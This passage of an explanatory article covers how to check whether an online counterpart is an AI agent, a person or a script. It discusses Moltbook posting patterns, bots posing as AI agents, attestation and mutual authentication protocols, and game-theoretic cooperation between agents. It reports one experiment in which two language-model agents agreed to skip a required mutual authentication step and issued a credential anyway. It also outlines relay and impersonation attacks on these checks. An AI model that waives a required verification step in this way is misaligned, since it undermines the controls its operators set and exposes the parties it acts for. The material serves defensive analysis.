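share flagged = *s*π + *f*(1 − π)

If the method flags 80 per cent of steered accounts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, a flagged share of 54.8 per cent means that 64 per cent of accounts are steered. If it wrongly flags 50 per cent of the others, only 16 per cent are steered, which is within Chen and colleagues' range. Nobody has measured either rate.

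An experiment could measure both. Researchers would register several hundred accounts on a forum like Moltbook and log what triggered each post. Agents would run some accounts undisturbed, waking at various intervals. In others, owners would approve drafts, edit them or dictate every word. Scripts would run the rest, some on timers and some with random delays. A second team would classify the accounts from their public posts alone, then compare its answers with the logs. At least one group of owners should try to avoid detection, because owners would have a reason to do so if a forum excluded steered accounts. Li also recommends controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting.

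Until then, cautious labels are better. In *Manufactured Authenticity*, Long and Huang (2026) drew on Li's approach to study 50,895 cryptocurrency wallets and described regular timing only as "automation-consistent". In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied 15 days of Moltbook posts by 3,479 authors in April and May. One author posted 6,384 times, about once every 3.4 minutes. Cha and Kim treat such volume as evidence of automation, but say they can't verify that every account is non-human.

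Even good labels would yield error rates only for accounts. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that no classifier could determine whether a human steered a particular post. For any post that an agent writes on its own initiative, a private instruction from its owner could have produced the same text at the same time, leaving an identical public record. The argument assumes that owners can give instructions in advance and that observers can't see them, so it wouldn't apply to a forum that published its members' prompts.

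*Behind the Prompt* allows one partial exception. If an agent posts a relevant comment a few seconds after a court announces a surprise ruling, its owner probably had no time to read the ruling and dictate a response. A slow comment proves nothing. The owner may have told the agent beforehand what position to take on such rulings, so a fast comment is better evidence of who chose the words than of who chose the opinion.

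Groups of accounts can still differ measurably. *Behind the Prompt* ranked accounts by signals such as a verified email address, a confirmed owner and reputation on the site. The top 40 per cent posted less regularly than the bottom 40 per cent and were less likely to post once and disappear. A forum that removed accounts for posting irregularly might therefore lose many of its highest-ranked accounts.

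### False names and false browsers

Companies that protect websites from bots have another kind of record, which covers visits to many sites. Pogorelec reports figures from one of them, Cequence, in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026). During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Attackers were trying out stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. They made about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from genuine agents across five industries that week.

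The name presumably made the visits look harmless, as sites increasingly want to admit agents that shop for customers. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85 per cent only read pages or compared products. Any single visit by the impostor might have passed as a customer's agent with a mistyped password. The full record exposed it, because no genuine shopping agent would open only the sign-in page hundreds of thousands of times and fail every time. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another attacker who posed as 32 AI bots while looking for credentials.

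The second case in Pogorelec's report was the reverse, a genuine agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new traffic appeared on a telephone company's sites. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, completed the extra security checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

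A browser update revealed that the suspicious traffic came from an operator's servers. The telephone company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but in the suspicious traffic its share rose from almost nothing to about 98 per cent in 48 hours. Thousands of separate customers don't all update that quickly, but an operator can update a fleet of browsers on its own servers in two days. The company let the traffic continue but monitored it.

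This evidence is stronger than the timing of posts on Moltbook, because an outside event affected everyone at a known moment and the ordinary customers served as a comparison. It shows that one operator controlled the browsers. It doesn't by itself show that a model was choosing what to click. Cequence could infer that only from other evidence, such as the launch the day before. The evidence also wouldn't distinguish an agent that decided to look at a bill from one whose customer had just told it to.

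Moltbook could run a similar check by changing the checklist that agents download. *Form Without Function* reports that daily posts halved when the site redesigned its checklist after 1 March. If Moltbook gave a new step to a random half of its accounts, those that began following it would probably be agents that read the file. An owner who dictated posts would have no reason to change, though an agent that followed the checklist could still post what its owner dictated at other times.

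Cequence and its competitor Arkose Labs both sell bot protection, so they have an interest in reporting that names can't be trusted. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose found no verified identity in 97.7 per cent of legitimate agent sessions between July and September. If that is roughly right, a website that rejected every unsigned agent would lose nearly all the legitimate ones. The furniture maker would do better to ask for a signature only when an agent places an order or changes a delivery address.

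### Asking a model to judge its partner

The maker's own agent reads every message, so the maker could ask it what kind of counterpart it is dealing with. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability, which it calls interlocutor awareness. Language models were shown a single response to a maths problem, a political question or another task, and asked which of five model families had written it. The families included GPT, Claude and Llama.

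Models were best at recognising responses from their own family, and many did so more than 90 per cent of the time. But a model that named its own family every time would score 100 per cent on this measure. F1 is a stricter score that also falls when a model attributes other families' responses to its own. On maths problems, GPT models had an F1 of only 0.37 out of 1 for recognising GPT responses.

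Models were right 33.8 per cent of the time about models released before their own training data ended, but only 14.9 per cent of the time about newer ones, which is below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five families. The maker's agent would therefore probably struggle with a counterpart that used a recently released model. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a newer test, makes the task harder by instructing the partner to imitate the model that is questioning it.

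Those experiments involve no people. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, asked models to tell people from AI, using 557 pairs of conversations from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, a person questioned two partners for five minutes and tried to work out which one was human. The judge in the new test read both conversations and answered the same question:

| Judge | All pairs | AI with no persona | AI playing a student |
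|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4% | Not given | About the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| The original human questioners | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

A short instruction telling an AI to play an introverted student interested in internet culture reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as judges to close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It hardly affected GPTZero, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model. But GPTZero identified ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows fixed rules, only 59 per cent of the time, while the two language models recognised it every time. A forum that wants to exclude both people and scripts would need both kinds of judge. Longer conversations didn't consistently improve accuracy.

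The paired format makes the judge's task easier than the maker's, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is a person. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77.4 per cent when it classified one conversation at a time. The AI partners were also older models, such as GPT-4.5, whose writing the judges may have seen in training.

With speech, by contrast, people did better than AI models. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models listened to recorded dialogues and were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people. Several of the models called almost every dialogue human. These models are no longer current, and the results for text suggest that newer ones generally do better.

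The maker also faces people posing as AIs, a deception that none of these experiments included. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, the AI tried to pass as human, not the other way round. A person who sent text written by a chatbot would get past even a perfect detector of AI writing.

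## One-way and mutual attestation

So far the furniture maker has done all the checking. The dealer's agent has shown its keys, its software and its server's location, but has learned nothing about the maker's agent. The dealer's agent will reveal how many chairs the showroom needs and perhaps the most the dealer will pay, and an altered program on the maker's side could pass these figures to a rival. If the dealer wants evidence about the maker's software before its agent reveals them, the two firms need mutual attestation.

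### What each direction proves

One-way attestation convinces only the party that asked for it. When the dealer's server signs a quote over the maker's nonce, the dealer learns nothing about the maker, because anyone can send a nonce. The quote is also weaker evidence for outsiders. If the maker later shows it to a bank, the bank can check the hardware's signature but can't tell when the server signed, because the bank didn't choose the nonce.

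| Check | Who is convinced | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer's server attests to the maker | The maker | The dealer's server has loaded the purchasing program it claims |
| The maker's server attests to the dealer | The dealer | The maker's server has loaded a sales program that keeps customers' figures private |
| Both, on the same connection | Both | Each is exchanging messages with the program it checked |

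Mutual attestation doesn't remove the limits of one-way attestation. Even if both checks work perfectly, two clerks could be negotiating through the agents, each clerk telling their own agent what to write.

### Tying the two checks together

Two one-way checks amount to mutual attestation only if they cover the same connection. Suppose an impostor connects to the maker as the dealer and to the dealer as the maker, and passes each side's nonce to the other. The impostor is then running the relay attack in both directions at once, and both firms receive valid quotes.

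A second attack is possible if both firms run the same program. The impostor waits for the maker's quote and sends it back as its own. The maker sees approved software, a genuine signature and the right nonces, because the quote came from its own server.

To prevent both attacks, each quote has to cover the whole exchange and name its sender. The maker's server could put this value in its quote:

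*H*("maker", *n*ₘ, *n*ₔ, *K*ₘ, *K*ₔ, *e*)

*H* is a hash function, *n*ₘ and *n*ₔ are the two nonces, *K*ₘ and *K*ₔ are the public keys made inside the two TEEs, and *e* is a value both sides derive from the established connection's secrets. The dealer's server uses the same formula with the label "dealer". A relayed quote therefore contains the wrong *e*, and a quote the impostor sends back to its source has the wrong label. Neither agent should send anything confidential until both quotes have passed verification.

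### InterSAGE's mutual protocol

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mutual protocol for agents from different organisations. Every agent has an identity card signed by a central registry. The card lists the agent's identifier, its public key and the upper limit on its permissions. Before signing a card, the registry checks the developer's signature, a hash of the agent's code and the operator's login. A separate component, the kernel, holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf, so the model never handles the key.

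When agent A contacts agent B, the exchange runs as follows:

1. A's kernel looks up both cards and checks the registry's signatures, the expiry dates and whether the registry has revoked either card.
2. A's kernel creates a nonce that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends both to B's kernel.
3. B's kernel checks the signature against the key on A's card, then creates and signs a nonce of its own and sends both back.
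4. A's kernel checks B's signature in the same way.
5. The session receives only those permissions that appear on both cards. If B has an access policy, for instance one that admits only certain developers, the policy can refuse A or narrow the permissions further.
6. The kernels hash the two nonces and two signatures together to make a shared secret, and each issues a session token with the agreed permissions and an expiry time.

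Step 5 suits an agent that delegates work to a similar agent. It is awkward for trade, because the dealer's agent needs permission to pay and the maker's agent needs permission to issue invoices, and the overlap between their permissions may include neither. The step is also one-sided, because the protocol has no matching stage at which A can apply its own policy to reject B.

Steps 2 to 4 have a more serious problem. As printed, each kernel signs only the nonce it chose. A therefore receives B's signature over B's own nonce, which an impostor could have recorded when B was talking to someone else. A nonce prevents replay only if the side that chose it checks that the other side signed it, so the fresh nonces here do not give the protection that Zou and colleagues claim. If each kernel signed both nonces, both names and a value from the connection, A would reject the old recording. The shared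 secret is also weak, because all four of its inputs travel between the parties and an eavesdropper can compute it unless some other encryption protects the messages. The paper presents a design and leaves detailed proofs to later publications, which may correct both problems.

Zou and colleagues call the exchange mutual attestation, but it doesn't measure either agent's software. The registry checks the code's hash when it issues the card. If the operator later replaces the program and the kernel keeps signing, the exchange still succeeds. Keeping the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes it harder to steal but doesn't by itself show which agent is asking for signatures. As printed, the protocol mainly lets each agent check who holds the other's key and who is responsible for it.

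Zou and colleagues describe three arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the exchange runs | Whom the agents must trust besides the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Shared host | One kernel holds both keys and needs no network messages | Whoever controls the machine |
| Trusted service | A separate service passes on the challenges, stores registry results and issues the tokens, while each agent's kernel keeps its own key | The service, and each other's kernel |
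| Direct | Each kernel consults the registry and checks the other's signature itself | Each other's kernel |

A mutual check adds little on a shared host, because the same kernel signs for both agents and checks its own signatures. The trusted service saves time by storing the registry's answers, but it may accept a card that the registry has since revoked. It also sits between the two agents, where an impostor would want to be. A maker and a dealer with no service in common would use the direct arrangement, which is slower because each side has to query the registry itself.

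### When language models run the exchange

A mutual exchange is a fixed sequence of steps, which a developer can either program or describe to the agent's model in prose. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, tried the second approach. They set up two organisations with two agents each, and each organisation used a different software framework. Ordinary tools created and checked the signatures, while the models selected each next step and copied the credentials between the tools and the other agent.

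In the first two tests, one in each organisation, an agent had to authenticate with an issuing agent and then obtain a credential from it. Each model did this 100 times per organisation. In the third test, agents from the two organisations authenticated each other over A2A, with 10 runs per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and smaller versions of both, so the completion rates are now mainly of historical interest.

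Those rates varied widely, even for a single model. GPT-4.1 succeeded in nearly every run within one organisation and between the two, but had a low completion rate within the other, although the prompts were almost the same. Some agents requested data they had already received. Others authenticated but then waited indefinitely instead of requesting the credential. Models also misspelled or dropped fields when copying credentials, which made the signatures invalid.

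Most of these failures were safe, because an agent with a broken credential gets nothing. In the one unsafe case, an agent failed to authenticate, but the two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough and issued the credential, even though their prompts required mutual authentication.

One such incident in about 800 runs with credentials at stake probably understates the risk from an impostor, because the agents in these runs were all trying to follow the procedure. An impostor would ask for the exception every time and give a plausible reason. Even if the reason made no difference and the true rate were one in 800, an impostor who tried 1,000 times would have about a 71 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

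Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that their results depend on their implementation and don't show that models can never run such procedures. They still plan to have fixed code pass the credentials instead of the model. The model would continue to decide when to start a conversation, whether to share a credential, and how to assess claims written in ordinary language.

Nguyen and Husain's simulation supports the same conclusion, since a date check in code stopped attacks that the models let through. Newer models would probably complete the exchange more often, but the order of the steps doesn't call for judgement, so there is no reason to let a model change it. The maker's software could keep one flag for "the dealer has passed" and another for "the dealer has confirmed that we passed", and hold back confidential messages until both are set. The model should not be able to set either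 flag. Fixed code would also be much faster, because the tools and ledger lookups together took less than 1 per cent of the time in the experiment.

### Who reveals first

One side has to send its evidence first, and a hostile partner can take it and disconnect. From a quote, that partner can learn which program and firmware the server runs, and therefore which known flaws to try. Some quotes also identify the processor, so the partner can recognise the same machine later even if it uses another name.

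Hashes can leak information too. Suppose the dealer attests to a system prompt containing the line "Don't pay more than €140 a chair", and the maker knows the rest of the wording from an earlier version. The maker can find the dealer's limit in at most 101 attempts by hashing the prompt with each whole number from 100 to 200 until the result matches the attested hash. The dealer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it, but then the maker can't compare the hash with a reference value unless somebody it trusts has seen both the number and the prompt.

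It makes sense for the side with less to hide to attest first. The maker's sales program may be a public release with a public price list, so its attestation quote would reveal little. If both sides have secrets, each can send its evidence to an outside verifier and show the other only a signed result. Each side then learns that the other's server meets the policy, without seeing the details in the evidence.

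*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), a draft for the IETF, addresses the same problem for records of what agents do rather than what software they run. The requesting side signs first, so the dealer would sign the order's terms, a nonce, the maker's name and a period of validity. The maker would check the order against its own rules, then sign a record of each rule's result and of whether it carried out the order, refused it or passed it to a person. Each side then acknowledges the other's record.

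The dealer is therefore bound to its order before the maker has committed to anything. To limit this risk, the draft makes the signed order valid only for the named maker and the stated period. It also allows the maker to produce only one record of action for each order, so the maker can't use one signature to justify two deliveries of 200 chairs.

If the maker never answers, the dealer can enter its half of the record in a public log and mark it as unanswered. Mih regards the entry as evidence that the dealer made the attempt. The log could reveal that the two firms trade with each other, so the draft recommends publishing only cryptographic commitments to the contents. Even then, someone who studies enough entries might reconstruct a firm's client list.

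An attacker who prefers a one-sided exchange may pretend to be unable to sign. The draft permits such an exchange only if the performing side's policy explicitly allows it, and requires the record to be marked as weaker. Mutual attestation of software needs the same rule. If the dealer's agent reports that its server has no TEE, the maker's agent shouldn't quietly continue with a one-way check, as the two agents did in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' experiment.

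### Two agents testing each other

Agents without TEEs could set each other timed tests. Xu and colleagues propose a two-way version of aCAPTCHA in which each agent writes a technical report with a question, sends it to the other and answers the one it receives. Both agents do this at the same time. Any agent can follow the public instructions Xu and colleagues have written for setting and marking the tests, so the two agents need no central server. An agent that hasn't read the instructions can still answer a test, in which case the check runs in only one direction.

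Xu and colleagues' trials were all one-way. Their agent passed at most 65 per cent of its sessions, so if two such agents tested each other independently, both would pass at most 42 per cent of the time (0.65²). The tests also take time to write. At the 20 to 50 milliseconds per token in their timing model, the three reports for a full session take 41 to 102 seconds, or 14 to 34 seconds per report on average. The time limit covers only the answers, so slow writing wouldn't make an agent fail, but it would delay a simple order by about a minute.

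Mutual testing also makes relaying easier. A person who wants to pass a one-way test has to find a model to answer it. In a network where every agent answers the tests it receives, other members will supply the answers. Someone without a model could contact two genuine agents at once and forward each one's test to the other, like the player in Conway's chess puzzle, and both agents would conclude that they had met an agent.

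Tying the answers to the connection doesn't help much, although it works for quotes. Suppose each agent had to send a hash of its answer combined with a value from its connection. The answers are short and many appear in the report, so the person in the middle could run a script that tries every word and number in the report until one produces the right hash. They could then hash that answer with the value from the other connection.

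### Attestation among many agents

The work of mutual attestation rises quickly with the size of a group. Each of *n* agents has to attest to the *n* − 1 others, for a total of *n*² − *n* attestations. Two agents need 2 attestations, 20 need 380, and 200 need 39,800.

*Careful Whisper* (Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by letting machines with TEEs pass on their results. If the maker's server has attested the dealer's, and the dealer's has attested a haulier's, the maker accepts the haulier's without checking it directly. The maker can reasonably rely on the dealer's result because it has verified the program that did the checking, and a working TEE prevents the dealer from altering that program. In the best case, each newcomer attests to one member and checks one member, so 200 machines need about 400 attestations.

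When two machines meet, they take these steps:

1. They open an encrypted connection and exchange their identifiers, the attestation methods they support and a compact summary of the machines they already trust.
2. One machine looks for the other on its list of trusted machines, and asks for attestation if it isn't there.
3. If the other machine is on the list or passes, the first copies any entries it lacks from the other's list.
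4. They swap roles and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Each entry records what the original check covered, so the maker can disregard a check less strict than its own. An entry can also include an expiry date. Machines with incompatible TEEs can also trust each other through a third machine that supports both methods.

Kocaoğullar and colleagues simulated networks of 20 to 200 machines over 500 rounds, with 100 random meetings in each round. Trust spread to most of the machines in every type of network, though it levelled off just below 90 per cent in some sparse ones. Trust stalled much earlier when machines relied only on their own checks, because many pairs never met. In fully connected networks, trust still spread, but more slowly, when three-quarters of attestations failed. The simulation used no real TEEs.

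The compact summary is a Bloom filter, which in the simulation was a row of 512 bits. Three hash functions assign each trusted machine three positions in the row, and the owner sets those bits to 1. The partner looks up its own entries and sends those that don't have all three bits set. As the row fills up, some entries seem to be present when they aren't. For a list of 200 machines, the usual formula gives an error rate of

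(1 − e^(−3 × 200/512))³ ≈ 0.33

so the partner would wrongly hold back about a third of the missing entries. This slows the spread of trust but doesn't admit any bad machines. The filter does have a cost in privacy, because the machines exchange it before either has attested. A stranger who can guess the form of an entry could test whether the maker's list probably includes a particular rival's server.

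The larger risk is that one compromised machine can mislead everyone. The basic protocol assumes that attackers can't break a TEE, but the forged Intel quotes show that some can. A forger who got in with one such quote could hand out a list of machines that nobody had attested, and honest members would copy it and pass it on. With direct attestation, the forger would have to deceive each member separately.

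Kocaoğullar and colleagues propose an extension for networks with controlled membership. Each machine signs the record of its own attestation, using a key that a central issuer replaces periodically. This prevents a compromised machine from inventing an attestation for an honest machine, although it can still forge its own. Members must also trust the issuer, which a fully decentralised network was supposed to avoid.

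### Shared roots of trust

The two checks in mutual attestation often depend on the same root of trust, so they are not independent. In InterSAGE, that root is the registry's signing key. Anyone who stole it could issue cards to a false maker and a false dealer, and both would pass. Zou and colleagues assume an honest registry and leave the theft of its key to other safeguards. Similarly, two servers with processors from the same manufacturer both depend on that manufacturer.

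Giving each side a different root doesn't necessarily make the exchange safer. Suppose each root independently has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised. With one shared root, the chance that both checks fail is 2 per cent. With separate roots, that chance falls to 0.04 per cent, but the chance that at least one check fails rises from 2 to 3.96 per cent. Separate roots are therefore worse if deceiving one party is enough to cause a leak.

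Requiring two roots for each side helps more. These could be the chip manufacturer's signature on the quote and a cloud company's signature on the processor's location. An attacker then has to defeat both to deceive either party. On the same assumptions, the chance of that is 0.04 per cent, even if the maker and the dealer rely on the same pair of roots.

### What mutual inspection adds

Mutual attestation can make cooperation possible where a check in one direction would not. Suppose the maker and the dealer each have a confidential sales forecast, and both would plan better with the two combined. Each has to send either its true forecast (cooperate) or a false one (defect) before seeing what the other sent. The first number in each cell is the maker's payoff:

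| | Dealer cooperates | Dealer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Maker cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Maker defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The maker gets more by defecting whatever the dealer does, with 5 instead of 3 if the dealer cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the dealer defects. The dealer faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

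One-way inspection doesn't change this result. Suppose the maker can read the dealer's program, but the dealer's program can't read the maker's. The dealer's program can't reward the maker for cooperating, because its move can't depend on the maker's. The maker therefore defects whatever it reads, so the dealer does best with a program that also defects.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that can read the other's text. Suppose both submit this one:

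*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If the maker submits anything else, the dealer's program defects and the maker gets at most 1. The dealer is in the same position, so neither gains by switching. This is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once and no court enforces the agreement.

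Mutual cooperation isn't the only equilibrium. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither can do better by switching to another, so the players still have to agree on the cooperative program beforehand. The comparison is also strict, since an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, relaxes this requirement with a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, even if their texts differ.

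### When one direction is enough

The dealer doesn't need to inspect the maker's program if the dealer can see what the maker has done before replying. Suppose the maker sends its forecast first, and the dealer can check whether the forecast is true before it replies. Without attestation, the dealer does best by defecting, no matter what it receives. The maker expects this and defects too, so each gets 1.

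Now suppose the dealer's server attests to a program that returns a true forecast if it receives one, and a false forecast otherwise. The maker gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The dealer also gets 3 instead of 1, so it has a reason to agree to the attestation. The dealer doesn't need an attestation from the maker, because its program responds to what the maker sent.

The maker doesn't have to be certain that the attestation is sound. Let *q* be the probability that the dealer's program reciprocates, and suppose that otherwise the dealer defects. Cooperating gives the maker 3*q* on average and defecting gives it 1 either way, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is greater than 1/3. The maker would need more confidence if it stood to lose more from being cheated.

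This only works if the dealer can recognise a false forecast. If it can't, the maker can send false figures and still collect the dealer's true ones, so the dealer would want to know what program produced the maker's figures. The attested program must also control whatever it promises. It can release a forecast it holds, but if it promises to accept delivery of 200 chairs, it depends on people at the showroom to take them in.

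### Why a hash of model weights is not a readable program

In both arrangements, somebody has to know how a program will respond to the other side. A hash can replace part of this knowledge. Tennenholtz's program only checks whether two texts are the same, which it can do by comparing hashes. It can get its own measurement from the TEE and compare it with the one in the other side's quote, so it doesn't need to contain its own hash, which would be impractical.

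A hash of the model weights is not enough, because an agent's actions also depend on its system prompt, memory and tools. The maker's agent might have orders to share its forecast with any copy of itself, while the dealer's agent, with identical weights, has orders to deceive every supplier. The maker's agent would then share its forecast because the hashes match, and the dealer would get 5 by deceiving it.

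Even a hash that covered the weights, prompt, memory and tools would show only that the two agents were the same. Tennenholtz's program cooperates with its copy because its text contains that rule, but nobody can read such a rule from billions of numerical weights. Two identical agents might both defect, or choose differently because the model's output varies from run to run. Testing the model beforehand would give the maker some idea of how often it cooperates, but wouldn't guarantee that it will cooperate in the next conversation.

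The firms can get much closer to the theorem if the model no longer decides whether to release the forecast. Each could load the same short, published program into a TEE and give it the forecast to hold. The program would release the true forecast only to a machine whose quote showed the same program on the same connection. Both firms could read the program, and the hash would show that the other side was running it. The models could discuss everything else.

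They would still depend on truthful inputs and sound hardware. A firm could load a false forecast into the correct program, so the program would need a way to check the figures, perhaps an auditor's signature. A firm that could forge a quote would gain 5 instead of 3 each time it cheated, and could use the same equipment against every partner it dealt with.

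## Choosing and combining the checks, with a worked example

The furniture maker could ask the dealer's agent for a signature, a delegation credential, an attestation quote, a timed test and six months of message logs. Asking for all of them would cost a lot and turn away many honest buyers. The maker can choose between them with a short procedure:

1. Name the harm.
2. Pick the question that bears on it: who holds this key, who answers for it, what software is running, or whether an AI or a person is choosing the messages.
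3. Choose the cheapest check that answers the question, counting the cost to honest counterparts.
4. Decide in advance what a failure triggers.
5. Check again when the session or the software changes.

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, US guidance for online services that people log in to, follows a similar sequence. An agency describes its service, rates the harm an impostor could do as low, moderate or high, and picks a level of assurance to match. It does this separately for each group of users, since a guest who makes one payment can do less damage than an administrator. It then adjusts the level for any harm the identity checks themselves cause, for example to privacy. With AI agents, the main harm of this kind is probably that the checks reject genuine agents that use slow models or run on ordinary servers.

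In the fourth step, it helps to treat missing evidence differently from wrong evidence. Under Mih's draft for signed records, a counterpart that can't sign may still trade if the other side's policy allows it, but a request whose details don't match must fail. The maker could likewise ask for a deposit when an order has no signature and refuse an order whose signature is invalid. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a written policy that states which strangers an organisation's agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what checks, and when they must withdraw.

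The checks need to be repeated on a schedule and also after certain events. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats assurance about a deployed agent as a point-in-time assessment that expires after a validity period, or earlier if a trigger occurs. For the dealer's agent, the triggers might be a new key, a new release of the program, a changed system prompt or an unfamiliar delivery address.

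### The checks side by side

| Check | Question | What a pass proves | Who can pass falsely | What the counterpart needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature over a nonce | Who holds this key? | The counterpart can use the key now | A thief, or anyone the owner lets use the key | A key pair |
| Delegation credential | Who answers for it? | A principal authorised the key's holder, within limits | A thief with the key | A principal willing to sign |
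| Attestation, with an endorsement of custody | What software is running? | A genuine TEE loaded a particular program | A relayer, if the quote isn't tied to the connection, or an intruder at the data centre | Special hardware, published code and a host that will vouch for it |
| Attested program with no operator input | AI or person? | The program's model wrote the messages | An operator who finds an overlooked input | All of the above, a small program and sole control of its account |
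| Timed computation | AI or person? (in part) | A program gave the answers | Any suitable script | An internet connection |
| Timed reading test | AI or person? (in part) | A model was probably within reach | A person with a model, or a script with recorded answers | A fast model |
| Record of behaviour | AI or person? (in part) | The activity fits a pattern | A person who schedules messages | Weeks or months of activity |

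Two checks work well together when they establish different facts or when different people can cheat them. For example, a delegation credential shows the maker who will pay, and a quote shows what program it is dealing with. But both must concern the same counterpart. If the credential names one key and the quote contains another, an impostor may have borrowed the quote from somebody else's machine. The dealer can prevent this mismatch by naming, in the credential, the key made inside the TEE.

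### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 counterparts apply to a forum for AI agents, which gives each of them a timed test. These figures are invented:

| Group | Applicants | Pass rate | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 900 | 90% | 810 | 90 |
| Unaided people and scripts | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | 59.4 |
| People with a model at hand | 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 846.6 | 153.4 |

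About 847 applicants pass, and the share of agents rises from 90 per cent to 95.7 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from removing unaided people and scripts, who fall from 6 per cent of applicants to less than 0.1 per cent of members. People with a model rise from 4.0 to 4.25 per cent because the test removes a larger share of the other applicants.

The test can't separate agents from people using a model, because both groups pass equally often. There are 22.5 agents for each such person before and after the test. A lower pass rate for both groups would make the forum smaller without changing that ratio. The agent in Xu and colleagues' trials can have achieved a pass rate of at most 65 per cent. At that rate, instead of 90 per cent, about 612 applicants would pass, and agents would still make up 95.7 per cent of them.

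Repeating the test doesn't help either. If the forum required five passes and the results were independent, only 59 per cent of genuine agents would get in (0.9⁵). The forum would turn away 369 genuine agents to raise genuine agents' share of the membership from 95.68 to 95.74 per cent.

It would do better to allow a second attempt. Of the 153 applicants who fail the single test, 90 are genuine agents, so a failure is weak evidence that the applicant is an impostor. With one retry, again assuming independent results, 891 of the 900 agents get in, while the expected number of unaided people and scripts who get in rises from 0.6 to 1.2. An agent whose model is always too slow will fail twice, and needs a longer time limit instead.

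To remove people with models, the forum needs a check that they pass less often than agents do. Suppose it studies six months of posts and expels 60 per cent of these people, but also 10 per cent of the agents. About 14 people and 729 agents remain, and the share of agents rises to 98 per cent. The two stages together have rejected 171 of the 900 agents. Nobody has measured the error rates of such a check on real accounts, so the forum couldn't know whether it had achieved this trade-off or a much worse one.

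### An agent-only forum

The risk for the forum is that members will mistake people's posts for agents' posts, so the fourth question is the relevant one. The easiest check to run is a timed reading test with a retry. It supports a promise that almost every member can call on a model, but not that no people take part.

To make the stronger promise, a forum could reserve a section for attested programs that accept no operator input. If 5 per cent of the 900 agents met that standard, the section would have 45 members. This seems a reasonable trade if the forum is meant to display conversations between agents, but a poor one if it is meant to attract many members.

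The forum also has to decide who runs the test. Xu and colleagues describe two arrangements. A forum can run its own server, which lets it set the time limits but requires it to keep writing new questions, or it can rely on a central provider that tests applicants for many services. Services that use the same provider share the cost, but a leak of its questions would affect all of them.

No timed test stops one owner from entering many agents. Moltbook had roughly 88 registered agents for each owner, and on a forum that ranks posts by votes, an owner with many agents would outvote owners with few. Reid and colleagues suggest linking each agent to a verified person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. The forum could then count one vote per owner. If an applicant won't name an owner, the forum could let the agent post but not vote.

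### A purchase between two firms' agents

The maker fears delivering 200 chairs and not getting paid, so it needs to know who holds the key and who is responsible for its use. A delegation credential and a check of the company register are enough. The maker needs attestation only if it has to send the dealer confidential data, and it doesn't need a timed test.

The credential matters to the bank as well. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, calls for proof of human authorisation and its limits. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched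 in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a transaction.

For orders above the credential's €30,000 limit, the maker could ask for a manager's approval. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes an identity service that records such approvals. An agent proposes an action, a person approves or declines it with a passkey (a login key held on a device), and the service adds the decision to a chain of records, each linked to the last by a hash. The service also carries evidence of a person's identity, such as a passport check or a company login, but each relying party decides what combination is enough. By default, a website must also prove control of its domain before the service releases this evidence to it.

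The service is in operation, but MacGuire documents only one website that uses it. Unlike a timed test, an approval shows that a person was involved. The maker wants that for a large order, but the operators of an agent-only forum don't.

If the credential is missing, the maker asks for payment in advance. If it is invalid, the maker refuses the order and calls the dealer on a number it already has. The maker checks again whenever the key, the delivery address or the usual size of an order changes.

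### A study of how agents behave

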